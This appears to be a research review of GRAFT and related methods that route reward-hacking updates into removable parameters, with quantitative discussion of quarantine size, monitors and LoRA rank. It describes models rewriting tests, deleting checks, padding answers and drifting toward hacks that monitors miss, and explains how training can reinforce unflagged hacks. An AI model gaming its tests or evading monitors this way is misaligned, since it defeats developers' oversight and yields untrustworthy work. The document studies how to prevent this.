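# Size and placement of removable parameters for containing reward hacking in language models

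## How removable parameters are used against reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a language model high reward in training while defeating the purpose of the task. It arises in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its numerical weights) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, a model rewarded whenever its code passes the tests can earn that reward by rewriting the tests instead of writing correct code.

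Some recent training methods let the model learn reward hacks but try to confine them to a set of parameters, called the quarantine, that the developer deletes before deployment. The trainable parameters that stay in the deployed model are called the kept parameters. How well this separation works plausibly depends on the quarantine's form, its size and the layers it covers. So far, researchers have tested these choices mostly on a related problem, the removal of knowledge during pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text). The results below come from reward-hacking experiments unless stated otherwise.

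### Monitors, and what happens when they miss things

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Models differ considerably in how readily they learn to cheat. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained eight open models by reinforcement learning on a task whose tests the models could rewrite, and only two learned to hack.

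Reward hacking can appear quickly in a model that rarely did it before. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model define its own version of the function that graded it. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end of training it hacked on about 79% of test problems.

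The obvious defence is a monitor, a program or second model that reads each attempt and flags the ones that look like hacks. The developer can then subtract a penalty from the reward of flagged attempts or drop them from training. This works well when the monitor catches every hack. Wong and colleagues reduced hacking to roughly zero with a perfectly accurate monitor and a penalty, and the model became slightly better at programming than one trained without the loophole. Khalifa and colleagues also had success with penalties. Every hack in their environment requires editing a file, so a simple comparison of the files before and after exposes all of them.

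Real monitors have blind spots, which are worse than random errors because a model can learn where they are. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem. Six fail and score 0. The other two succeed by hacking and score 1, but the monitor flags only one of them. The common training algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each attempt with the average of its group, here 0.25, so it reinforces both hacks equally. If a penalty cancels the flagged hack's reward, the average drops to 0.125 and the unflagged hack is the only attempt above it. GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which has shrunk, so it now reinforces the unflagged hack about 50% more strongly.

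There are hints of this in less artificial conditions. When hacking broke out despite a monitor in Wong and colleagues' runs, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the monitor, another language model, was less accurate on long answers. Wong and colleagues had too few such runs to determine whether the model was evading the monitor.

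### Changing where a model learns

In gradient routing, the developer instead uses the monitor's verdict to choose which parameters each training example can change. For each example, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which each parameter should move. Ordinarily, every example changes every trainable parameter. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by zero for the parameters that the example should not change. The whole network still takes part in producing the output.

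The idea comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. They added new neurons to a network, routed the unwanted data to them during training, then ablated them (switched them off or deleted them). They first tried this on knowledge removal, using a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and routing stories about forests and trees to the new neurons. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, the method removed more of the unwanted knowledge than retraining on filtered data, the usual gold standard. They attributed this to absorption, the tendency of updates from unlabelled examples to land in the new neurons because those neurons already hold the relevant features.

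Cloud and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement-learning test that closely resembles the reward-hacking problem. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing two goals, one wanted and one unwanted. The supervisor could tell which goal the agent had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were supervised. Ordinary training with a penalty produced an agent that avoided the unwanted goal under supervision and headed for it otherwise. Gradient routing sent the two behaviours to separate modules. With 5% supervision, the module for the wanted goal did about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

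A modern language model is a stack of transformer layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which processes each position separately. The feed-forward block expands its input into a large set of hidden neurons, then compresses the result back to the original size. The width of an added or reserved piece of this block is the number of hidden neurons it contains.

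An adapter or an expert could serve as a quarantine for reward hacking. An adapter is a small set of new trainable weights attached to a pretrained model whose original weights stay fixed. It can be a set of extra hidden neurons or a low-rank adapter, which changes an existing weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. The inner dimension these matrices share, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. An expert is larger, usually a complete feed-forward block that sits beside others like it, with a small gating network that sets how much each one contributes.

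### GRAFT, step by step

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, brought the idea to reward hacking in language models. Their method, published in October 2026, is called GRAFT, for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning. It adds two branches of new neurons to the feed-forward block of every layer, one for the kept parameters and one for the quarantine, and freezes everything else. For an input $x$ the block then computes

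$$\text{MLP}(x) + g_{\text{kept}}(x) + g_{\text{quar}}(x), \qquad g(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big).$$

Here $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ map the input to the branch's hidden neurons, SiLU is a smooth activation function, $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the result back. The two branches together are equivalent to a wider feed-forward block. Since $W_{\text{down}}$ starts at zero, neither branch has any effect until training begins.

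Each training step then runs as follows.

1. The model attempts a batch of target tasks with both branches active. It also attempts a smaller batch of anchor tasks with the quarantine switched off. In the main experiment the anchor tasks come from a separate environment that offers no hacks.
2. The monitor flags some of the target attempts. Their reward stays as it was.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, leaving flagged attempts out of that average. Flagged hacks tend to score high. With them included, the attempts that train the kept parameters would look worse than average as a group, and Ward and colleagues found that this made the deployed configuration unstable.
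4. Flagged attempts update only the quarantine, with their gradient doubled. Unflagged attempts update both branches. Anchor attempts update only the kept parameters.

Writing $L$ for the summed loss over each kind of attempt, the gradients in the last step are, up to a common scale,

$$g_{\text{kept}}^{\text{update}} = \nabla\big[L_{\text{unflagged}} + 0\cdot L_{\text{flagged}} + L_{\text{anchor}}\big], \qquad g_{\text{quar}}^{\text{update}} = \nabla\big[L_{\text{unflagged}} + 2\cdot L_{\text{flagged}}\big].$$

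After training, the developer deletes the quarantine and deploys the rest.

The doubling matters for the question of size. When a flagged attempt updates only one of two equal branches, it changes the model's behaviour roughly half as much as it would by updating both. Without the doubling, flagged hacks would spread more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty after all. The factor of 2 compensates for this, provided that the branches have the same number of parameters.

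Adam, the standard optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. If that estimate came from the routed gradients, the division would cancel out much of the effect of multiplying them by 0 or 2. GRAFT therefore computes the estimate from the gradients before routing.

The anchor updates directly optimise the configuration that the developer means to deploy. Without them, nothing in training would do so, because all the target attempts come from a model with both branches active.

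### The Countdown-Code experiment

Ward and colleagues ran their main test on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in the Countdown environment that Khalifa and colleagues built. In Countdown, an arithmetic game, the player must reach a target using each given number once. For example, given 44, 19 and 35 and the target 98, the player could answer 44 + 19 + 35. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test that checks the answer, and it returns both. It earns full reward if the solution it returns passes the test it returns.

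That arrangement lets the model cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes (a trivial-test hack), removing the check that each number appears exactly once, or swapping in an easier problem. Answers to the original problem are still easy to check, so the experimenters can count hacks exactly. An attempt is a hack if it earns the reward without solving the original problem. They gave GRAFT a monitor that flagged every trivial-test hack and nothing else.

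Ward and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on worked solutions that Khalifa and colleagues had collected from OpenAI's o4-mini, so that the model would find hacks more consistently. About 1.2% of these solutions contained hacks that nobody had asked for, and Khalifa and colleagues had shown that training on the collection made several models hack heavily once reinforcement learning began. The resulting model, called the base model below, hacked on 4.7% of attempts. In a clean version of the task, where hacking was impossible, it solved 60.2% of problems.

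Ward and colleagues trained GRAFT with eight random seeds and each baseline with three. With no intervention, the model came to use trivial-test hacks on most attempts, and training collapsed in two of the three runs. A reward penalty eliminated trivial-test hacks but led the model to remove the number check on about 26% of attempts, and the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer whose only monitor detected trivial-test hacks would have seen no hacking. When they ranked the baselines by what such a developer could observe, a penalised model that hacked on 28% of attempts came first.

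With both branches active, the GRAFT model used trivial-test hacks on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the quarantine reduced hacks of all kinds to 1.6% (standard error 0.4), below the base model's rate. The clean solve rate after deletion was 79.2% (standard error 1.0), 19 points above the base model's, though the paper's main text gives the gain as roughly 16.

Training only on the anchor tasks, which were ordinary programming problems, produced no hacking but improved Countdown performance only slightly, so the anchors do not explain GRAFT's gain. Training both branches on every attempt and then deleting one gave the same task performance as GRAFT but left hacks on about 22% of attempts. Deleting half of the new neurons is therefore not enough, because the routing has to put the hacks in the half that is deleted.

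GRAFT's advantage over other methods is less certain. Inoculation prompting instructs the model to hack during training and drops the instruction afterwards. It did as well as GRAFT on both measures when only half of the prompts allowed hacks.

The unflagged hacks never became common during GRAFT training, which makes the experiment harder to use for choosing a container. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already getting full reward from trivial tests has little to gain from discovering another hack. The quarantine clearly held the flagged hacks, but it had few unflagged ones to absorb, so the low final hack rate is weak evidence about its capacity for them.

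Their smaller experiments are a harder test of that capacity. They trained SmolLM2-135M, a model about one-sixtieth the size, in six toy environments. In some of these, hacks that the monitor didn't flag kept appearing throughout training. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for padding its answer with "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor missed only "indeed". Penalising flagged answers produced a model that said "indeed" constantly. Across the six environments, GRAFT left less hacking than any other method they tried, but its results still depended on the monitor. In an arithmetic environment with the same padding words, swapping which hacks the monitor could detect left the deployed model hacking about 60% of the time.

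They also tried a version without reinforcement learning, in which Qwen3-32B learned to imitate recorded programming sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of the sessions with hacks were labeled. When a prompt told the trained models to cheat, the GRAFT model hacked on none of 99 test tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on data with every hack removed. The unlabeled hacks were already in the training data, so a failure to discover them cannot explain GRAFT's result. But each method had only one training run, and without the cheating prompt, the version with no routing also hacked rarely and solved more tasks than GRAFT.

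### What a choice of container trades off

After a developer deletes the removable parameters, the remaining hack rate shows how much of the unflagged hacking they had absorbed, and the drop in honest task performance shows how much wanted capability the deletion removed.

Catching missed hacks in the quarantine conflicts with keeping the wanted skill out of it. Honest attempts are unflagged too, so they update both branches just as missed hacks do, and some of what the model learns from them can end up in the quarantine. Ward and colleagues give this as a possible reason why GRAFT often does worse on the wanted task than a reward penalty. A larger quarantine might catch more of the missed hacks but also more of the skill, while a smaller one might spare the skill but let hacks through. Neither effect has been tested by varying the quarantine's size.

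GRAFT does not settle the question of size, because its two branches were the same size in every experiment (64 neurons each per layer in Qwen3-8B). Ward and colleagues expected unequal branches to work as well but left them to future work, and they did not systematically study or try to optimise adapter size. As of 6 December 2026, no newer published work appears to have varied the size of a quarantine for reward hacking. Any study that does so will also have to reconsider the factor of 2, because the justification for that factor assumes equal branches.

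Most of the evidence on size therefore has to come from pretraining. Anthropic, for example, describes a method called GRAM that adds small modules of extra neurons to every feed-forward block and deletes a module to remove knowledge of a specialised subject, such as biology with dangerous uses. The added parameters are much the same as GRAFT's, but the training data differs. A pretraining corpus doesn't change in response to what the model learns, whereas in reinforcement learning, removable parameters that learn one hack can change which hacks the model tries next.

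## How an unflagged hack's update divides between removable and kept parameters

GRAFT updates both branches when the monitor misses a hack, so whatever the kept parameters learn from that attempt stays in the deployed model. The method therefore works only if something steers these updates into the removable parameters, or keeps them small or rare.

Nobody has published a direct measurement of this division for reward hacking. The evidence below comes from reinforcement learning with reward hacks, removing knowledge during pretraining, and fine-tuning pretrained models to imitate examples that combine a wanted and an unwanted trait.

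### The absorption hypothesis

Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption because routing a few labelled examples seemed to localise much more than those examples. In one pretraining experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the vector that a 303-million-parameter model passes from layer to layer. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas".

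Their explanation has three steps.

1. Routed examples create features in the quarantine (patterns that its neurons respond to) that are useful for a broader range of data.
2. These features also become active on related examples that nobody labelled, and they reduce the model's error on those examples.
3. With less error left to correct, training does not build the same features elsewhere.

Step 2 can happen only if the quarantine helps process unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, a design that gives each kind of data its own expert and runs only one expert per layer on any input. In their experiment, labelled forest stories trained a forest expert, while unlabelled ones trained the expert for all other data. Deleting the forest expert removed the forest knowledge only when every forest story had a label.

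The separation may not last even when both parts are active. Cloud and colleagues tested a version of their gridworld reinforcement-learning setup in which both modules always contributed equally. Early in training, routing made the modules specialise somewhat, but on average the effect faded. Both of GRAFT's branches also contribute at full strength on every target attempt, although its anchor updates add a pressure that the gridworld version lacked.

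### A two-branch calculation

A small calculation shows why existing features would attract updates. It is only an illustration and leaves out most of what happens in a real network. Suppose that each branch has one neuron that responds to hacks. On an unflagged hack, the quarantine's neuron has strength 3 and the kept branch's neuron has strength 1. Multiplying each strength by the neuron's output weight and adding the results gives a score,

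$$z = 3\,w_{\text{quar}} + 1\,w_{\text{kept}},$$

and a higher score makes the hack more likely. The hack earned reward, so the training step raises $z$. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the score, so $w_{\text{quar}}$ grows by $3\eta$ and $w_{\text{kept}}$ by $\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The score changes by

$$\Delta z = 3\cdot 3\eta + 1\cdot\eta = 9\eta + \eta.$$

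The quarantine supplies 9/10 of the change, and the developer removes that part by deleting the quarantine. Strength increases a neuron's share in two ways: the stronger neuron gets a larger weight change, and each unit of that change has a larger effect on the score.

GRAFT uses Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the steps become more alike. A sign-like update roughly approximates this by moving every weight by the same amount $\eta$ in the helpful direction. The score then changes by $3\eta + \eta$, and the quarantine's share drops to 3/4. With real Adam, the share could fall anywhere between 3/4 and 9/10. If most of the quarantine neuron's recent gradients came from hacks, its strong response to them will have enlarged its divisor, and the share will be close to 3/4. If most came from honest attempts to which both neurons respond similarly, their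 divisors will be similar too, and the share will be close to 9/10.

Width enters when each branch has many such neurons. With $n$ neurons of strength $s$ in each branch, the quarantine's share is

$$\frac{n_{\text{quar}}\,s_{\text{quar}}^2}{n_{\text{quar}}\,s_{\text{quar}}^2+n_{\text{kept}}\,s_{\text{kept}}^2}\ \text{(gradient descent)},\qquad \frac{n_{\text{quar}}\,s_{\text{quar}}}{n_{\text{quar}}\,s_{\text{quar}}+n_{\text{kept}}\,s_{\text{kept}}}\ \text{(sign-like)}.$$

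| Quarantine width | Kept width | Strengths (quarantine, kept) | Quarantine's share, gradient descent | Quarantine's share, sign-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 1, 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 64 | 3, 1 | 69% | 43% |
| 64 | 64 | 1, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 64 | 64 | 3, 1 | 90% | 75% |

When the features are equal, the split depends only on the widths, so a quarantine of 16 neurons beside 64 kept neurons gets 20% of the change. GRAFT starts in roughly this condition. The input weights of its new neurons are random, so neither branch responds to hacks more than the other. The output weights are zero, so no gradient reaches the input weights on the first step and only the output weights move, as in the example.

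Flagged hacks then build features only in the quarantine, and the strength of those features starts to matter more than the quarantine's width. In the example, the narrow quarantine reaches an even split once its features are twice as strong as those in the kept parameters under gradient descent, or four times as strong under the sign-like update.

The quarantine's size should therefore matter most at the start of training. Most of the update from an unflagged hack in the first few steps will go to the kept parameters unless the quarantine is wide. Once many flagged hacks have trained the quarantine, even a narrow one could receive most of the update. This is one argument for giving the quarantine hack-related features before training begins.

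### Absorption, inoculation and preempted exploration

Ward and colleagues offer absorption as one of three possible reasons why GRAFT works. What the kept parameters learn from unflagged hacks is roughly a product of three quantities:

$$\text{number of unflagged hacks}\times\text{size of each update}\times\text{kept parameters' share of it}.$$

Absorption makes the last quantity smaller. Preempted exploration reduces the number of unflagged hacks, and seems to have done so in Countdown-Code, where trivial tests already earned full reward. This reduction can happen only in reinforcement learning, because a fixed training set contains the same hacks whatever the model does.

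Inoculation reduces the size of each update. The name comes from inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) attributes that method's effect to a prompt making an unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. The quarantine could have the same effect without a prompt, because the model has little to learn from an unflagged hack if the quarantine's features already make that hack likely.

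When the model has just two options, the update to an option's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the option's current probability. A hack that the model already chooses 90% of the time therefore produces one-ninth of the update that it would at 10%. This reduces the total update when the model imitates a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, however, the model also attempts the likelier hack nine times as often, so the total update is the same. A hack that started at 10% would have to pass 90% before the total update per step fell below its starting level, assuming that its reward advantage stayed the same. Inoculation by a quarantine may therefore protect less in reinforcement learning than in imitation.

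The three-step hypothesis of Cloud and colleagues combines inoculation with absorption, because its second step is about reducing error on unlabelled examples. From here on, "absorption" refers only to how an update divides between removable and kept parameters.

The three explanations have different implications for size, though nobody has tested them:

- **Preempted exploration** needs a quarantine just large enough to learn the flagged hacks quickly and perform them reliably. Extra neurons would add little.
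- **Inoculation** needs enough capacity to make the unflagged hacks likely as well. The size of the kept branch would matter much less.
- **Absorption** depends on the ratio between the two branches at first, and on what the quarantine has learned later.

Preempted exploration cannot explain why GRAFT worked with the fixed recordings used for Qwen3-32B, or in the toy environments where unflagged hacks kept appearing throughout training.

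### Gradient measurements

The most direct evidence for absorption comes from pretraining. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In each layer, their method, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons as the quarantine. Spanish stories updated only these parameters. A quarter of the English stories trained the model with the quarantine switched off, and the rest updated all parameters.

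After training, Shilov and colleagues ran the model on test stories in both languages and computed gradients without routing, treating every story as unlabeled. For each story they recorded the relative gradient norm, $|\nabla_\theta|/|\theta|$, which is the size of the gradient divided by the size of the parameters. Spanish stories gave larger values in the quarantine than in the kept parameters, and English stories did the reverse. The quarantine also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. They concluded that absorption occurs and reinforces itself as training goes on.

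The evidence is weaker for the parameters that stay in the model. English text updated them only slightly more than Spanish text did. But in other runs where a fifth of the Spanish stories had no label, deleting the removable parameters still removed Spanish well. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size, so the kept parameters may have changed without learning much Spanish.

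The relative measure also gives higher values for a small quarantine. The kept part of each layer has 31 times as many heads and neurons, so if individual weights are of similar size, its norm is more than five times the quarantine's. A gradient of the same absolute size would then measure more than five times larger in the quarantine than in the kept part. The measurements show that the quarantine specialised in Spanish, but not what fraction of each update it received.

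Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in reinforcement learning. In exploratory runs in their toy environments, gradient norms did not differ strongly between the two branches, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

One plausible reason for the difference is that GRAFT starts from a pretrained model. The bilingual model started with no Spanish features, and training on the labelled stories built them in the quarantine. SmolLM2 already has features for words such as "indeed", and both of GRAFT's branches can read them from the frozen layers, so the quarantine has a smaller advantage. If this explanation is right, pretraining results will overstate how much a quarantine of a given size absorbs in reinforcement learning.

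### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues' experiments with SmolLM2-135M are the best available test of how a quarantine affects unflagged hacks in reinforcement learning. The table lists the six environments, and its last two columns describe the model before training. Those columns come from rounded rates, so the flagged shares are approximate.

| Task | Hack that earns extra reward | Hacks the monitor misses | Hack rate at start | Share of those hacks flagged |
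|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it more than once | Repeats with other words in between | 0.3% | 33% |
| Add three-digit numbers | Padding with "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Answers without "indeed" | 14.7% | 81% |
| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other text between entries | 4.7% | 30% |
| Answer questions about objects | The same padding words | Answers with only "indeed" | 8.0% | 20% |
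| Name a city's country | The same padding words | Answers without "indeed" | 3.7% | 59% |
| Answer questions in a given persona | Flattering words such as "lovely" | Answers without "beautiful" | 3.0% | 33% |

Half of the prompts in each environment offer no reward for hacking, and the model can learn to distinguish them from the rest. For example, padding earns extra reward only for cities in the Americas. Both branches have 16 neurons in each of the model's 30 layers. Ward and colleagues adjusted the hacks and monitors until ordinary training led to frequent flagged hacks and a reward penalty failed to stop the unflagged ones. They did not adjust the hacks and monitors to suit GRAFT, but the environments don't show how often real monitors fail in this way.

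When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged attempts or dropped them from training, the model hacked almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. With GRAFT and both branches active, the model did not learn to avoid the monitor. Deleting the quarantine then brought both flagged and unflagged hacking close to zero.

The anchor updates may partly explain why the deployed model did not hack. In these experiments they came from the same environment, with a penalty on flagged hacks, so they directly trained the kept parameters against hacking. But the penalty does not seem essential. In a variation whose anchor prompts offered no reward for hacking, the deployed model still did not hack, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt.

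In some runs, the deployed configuration's hack rate fell only after the full model's reward had levelled off. The kept parameters had apparently learned some hacking and lost it later. The division of updates may have started out nearly even and then shifted towards the quarantine, but the anchor updates could also have trained the hacking away. A low hack rate at the end of training therefore does not show that the quarantine received most of the updates from the beginning.

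#### Cutting the monitor's recall

Ward and colleagues also lowered the monitor's recall, the fraction of detectable hacks that it flagged, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, choosing the missed hacks at random. GRAFT left less hacking than a reward penalty did at every level, and it often reduced hacking substantially even at a recall of 0.1.

Routing alone would not produce that result. At a recall of 0.1, 90 of every 100 detectable hacks go unflagged and update both branches, while the 10 flagged ones update only the quarantine, with double weight. If each ordinary update counts as one unit, the quarantine receives 110 units and the kept branch 90. If equal units meant equal learning, the kept branch would hold 45% of what the model learned about these hacks, and deleting the quarantine would leave a lot of hacking behind. Absorption, inoculation or the anchor updates must have caused the difference,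 and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

This is a fairly easy test of generalisation, however. The monitor missed these hacks at random, so they were the same kind of behaviour as the ones it caught, and features learned from flagged uses of "indeed" will also respond to unflagged ones.

#### Swapping the flagged and unflagged hacks

Swapping the detectable and undetectable hacks can make the quarantine less effective. In the addition task, this swap left the deployed model hacking about 60% of the time. When Ward and colleagues made the same swap in the city and persona tasks, GRAFT still reduced hacking to about zero.

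The paper attributes the two successes to the monitor's continued ability to detect a substantial fraction of the hacks. The starting rates support this. The swap lowers the flagged share from about 59% to 41% in the city task and raises it from about 33% to 67% in the persona task, but lowers it from about 81% to 19% in the addition task.

A low initial share of flagged hacks cannot be the whole explanation, because the object task also begins with only about 20% of its hacks flagged, and GRAFT works there. The share can change a lot as the model learns which hacks earn the most reward. In the original addition task, ordinary training led mostly to hacks containing "indeed". If this also happened after the swap, the model would have moved towards the hacks that the monitor now missed. Few flagged examples would then have trained the quarantine, while more and more of the hacking updates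 would have changed the kept parameters too.

#### How far the quarantine's features generalise

Absorption and inoculation both depend on features learned from flagged hacks responding to other kinds of hacks. Ward and colleagues tested this by giving the Qwen3-8B model they had trained on Countdown-Code LeetCode problems in a similar two-file format. With both branches active, the model hacked on 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the base model. In most of these hacks, it wrote the visible test's expected answers directly into the solution, which is impossible in Countdown-Code. Deleting the quarantine reduced the rate to 9.9%.

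So the quarantine had learned something broader than replacing tests. But when Ward and colleagues tried five more prompt formats that differed more from the training format, the extra hacking persisted in only one, where the model could see the tests but not edit them. In the other four, the hack rate with both branches active stayed within about two percentage points of the base model's.

### Adapters trained first and then frozen

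Training with a frozen quarantine that already contains the unwanted behaviour isolates the effect of inoculation. Frozen parameters cannot absorb anything, so any protection must come from their effect on the rest of the training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) built such a quarantine in three stages in *Inoculation Adapters*.

1. They trained a low-rank adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
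2. They froze it, attached a new adapter, and trained the new one on examples showing both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. They discarded the frozen adapter and kept the new one.

Their experiments fine-tuned models on fixed examples. They used no reinforcement learning, and the models produced no reward hacks during training. In one of the nine set-ups, the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait was speaking French, and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that a model can develop after training on narrow harmful examples. The frozen adapter was trained on ordinary conversations rewritten to be badly misaligned. It reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model spoke French about as well.

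Averaged over the nine set-ups, the frozen adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than the other methods but kept less of the wanted one. The averages have wide confidence intervals, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Riché and colleagues also tested versions with gates that could learn to turn the frozen adapter down. These versions kept more of the wanted trait and suppressed less of the unwanted one.

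Two control experiments help separate the effect of an adapter's content from that of its size. A frozen adapter with random weights, scaled to the same overall magnitude, did about as well as no frozen adapter. One trained on an unrelated trait helped in several set-ups, but much less than one trained on the right trait. Adapters trained on conversations unrelated to the later training data worked about as well as adapters trained on matching ones, as long as the conversations showed the right trait.

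The model's initial loss on the mixed data was also lower in most set-ups when the frozen adapter was attached, as inoculation predicts. Riché and colleagues also suggest that if the new adapter learns some of the unwanted trait, that learning may build on the frozen adapter and stop working once the frozen adapter is removed. If the same is true of GRAFT, some hacking updates could reach the kept parameters and still do little harm after the removable ones are deleted. However, the new adapter may also learn the wanted trait in a form that depends on the frozen adapter, so that trait could stop working too.

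Evidence conflicts on whether the quarantine should keep learning. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with a frozen quarantine trained only on the labelled hacks. GRAFT did better, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain its effect. But each method had one training run, and the result does not show that absorption made the difference. GRAFT's quarantine also learns from unlabelled hacks during training, so it could have done better by improving at inoculation.

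The opposite result appears in a comment on *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, a post announcing the adapter work. One of the developers recalls that unfreezing the adapter at a low learning rate in one set-up added little suppression and caused a significant loss of the wanted trait. However, the unfrozen adapter had no routing to steer wanted and unwanted updates to different places.

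Neither comparison covers reinforcement learning. The post predicts that a frozen adapter would distort exploration there, as inoculation prompting can, because a model that hacks from the first step will produce fewer honest attempts to learn from. GRAFT's quarantine has no effect at the start of training, so it avoids this problem at first, but the full model can still come to hack on most attempts later.

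### Whether more capacity can make up for poor generalisation

Ward and colleagues say the main way GRAFT can fail to remove hacking is that what the quarantine learns from flagged hacks may not generalise to unflagged ones. A larger quarantine would probably be a poor fix.

In the two-branch example, if the features do not respond to the unflagged hack, both branches have strength 1 and the update is divided by width alone. The quarantine would need nine times as many neurons as the kept branch to receive 90% of the hack's update. It would then also receive about 90% of the updates from honest attempts, because width affects both equally. Features that respond to hacks are more selective. A quarantine as wide as the kept branch, with a strength of 3 on hacks and 1 on honest attempts, would receive 90% of the hacking updates and half of the honest ones under gradient descent.

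More capacity could still help if the quarantine were too small to represent the flagged hacks well. With more neurons, it might learn a general tendency to exploit the scoring as well as particular tricks. Or it might instead store each trick separately and generalise less. No experiment on reward hacking shows which of these happens. Riché and colleagues used rank 32 by default, so their work does not show which happens in fine-tuning either.

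The available evidence suggests that what the quarantine learns matters more than its size. The random adapter had the same size and magnitude as the trained one but gave no protection. In the addition task, the quarantine had 16 neurons per layer both times, and GRAFT succeeded or failed depending on which hacks the monitor flagged. A developer facing that failure would probably gain more by getting the monitor to flag a wider variety of hacks than by adding neurons.

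## Low-rank adapters and the choice of rank

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply, which makes it an obvious candidate for a quarantine. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trainable product to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ maps $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs to $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, $A$ has $r$ rows of length $d_{\text{in}}$ and $B$ has $r$ columns of length $d_{\text{out}}$. The adapter measures the input along each row of $A$ and adds a multiple of the matching column of $B$ to the output. The rank $r$ is the number of these row-column pairs, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Training normally starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so a new adapter has no effect.

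The adapter has $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ parameters. One of the feed-forward matrices in Qwen3-8B maps 4,096 inputs to 12,288 outputs and holds about 50.3 million weights.

| Rank | Adapter parameters | Fraction of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 0.03% |
| 8 | 131,072 | 0.26% |
| 32 | 524,288 | 1.04% |

Each feed-forward block has three matrices of this size, so rank-16 adapters on all three would have 786,432 parameters per layer, the same number as the 64 neurons in each of GRAFT's branches. Any difference between the two forms at that size must therefore come from how they learn.

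### What rank can hold a hack

In their programming runs, Wong and colleagues trained the model through a rank-32 adapter, which was enough for it to learn the reward hack. They used no other rank, so a much lower one might also have worked.

The evidence on lower ranks comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, without reward hacks. For *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems. A rank-1 adapter did as well as training every weight when each used its best learning rate.

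They had expected this from a rough count of information. An attempt that passes or fails gives the model about one bit to learn from, however long the answer is. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides about 320,000 bits, while rank-1 adapters on all of the model's matrices have about 3 million parameters. The same count works for GRAFT's main experiment, where 200 steps used at most about 205,000 target attempts and rank-1 adapters on Qwen3-8B's feed-forward matrices would have 1.77 million parameters. The count shows only that there is enough room, not that a rank-1 change can express a particular hack.

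In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained adapters with far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter by learning only how to recombine the main directions of the existing weights. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 76% to 91%, and with 120 parameters it reached 95%. Training the model to imitate worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% at the same sizes. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model store every detail of a solution, while reinforcement learning picks out what affects the reward. A quarantine for recorded hacks, as in GRAFT's Qwen3-32B experiment, may therefore need a higher rank than one for hacks that the model discovers itself.

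These tiny adapters probably strengthen abilities that the model already has, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Many reward hacks would also use existing abilities. GRAFT's base model already hacked occasionally, so training only had to make hacking more common. A hack that depended on new knowledge might need more capacity.

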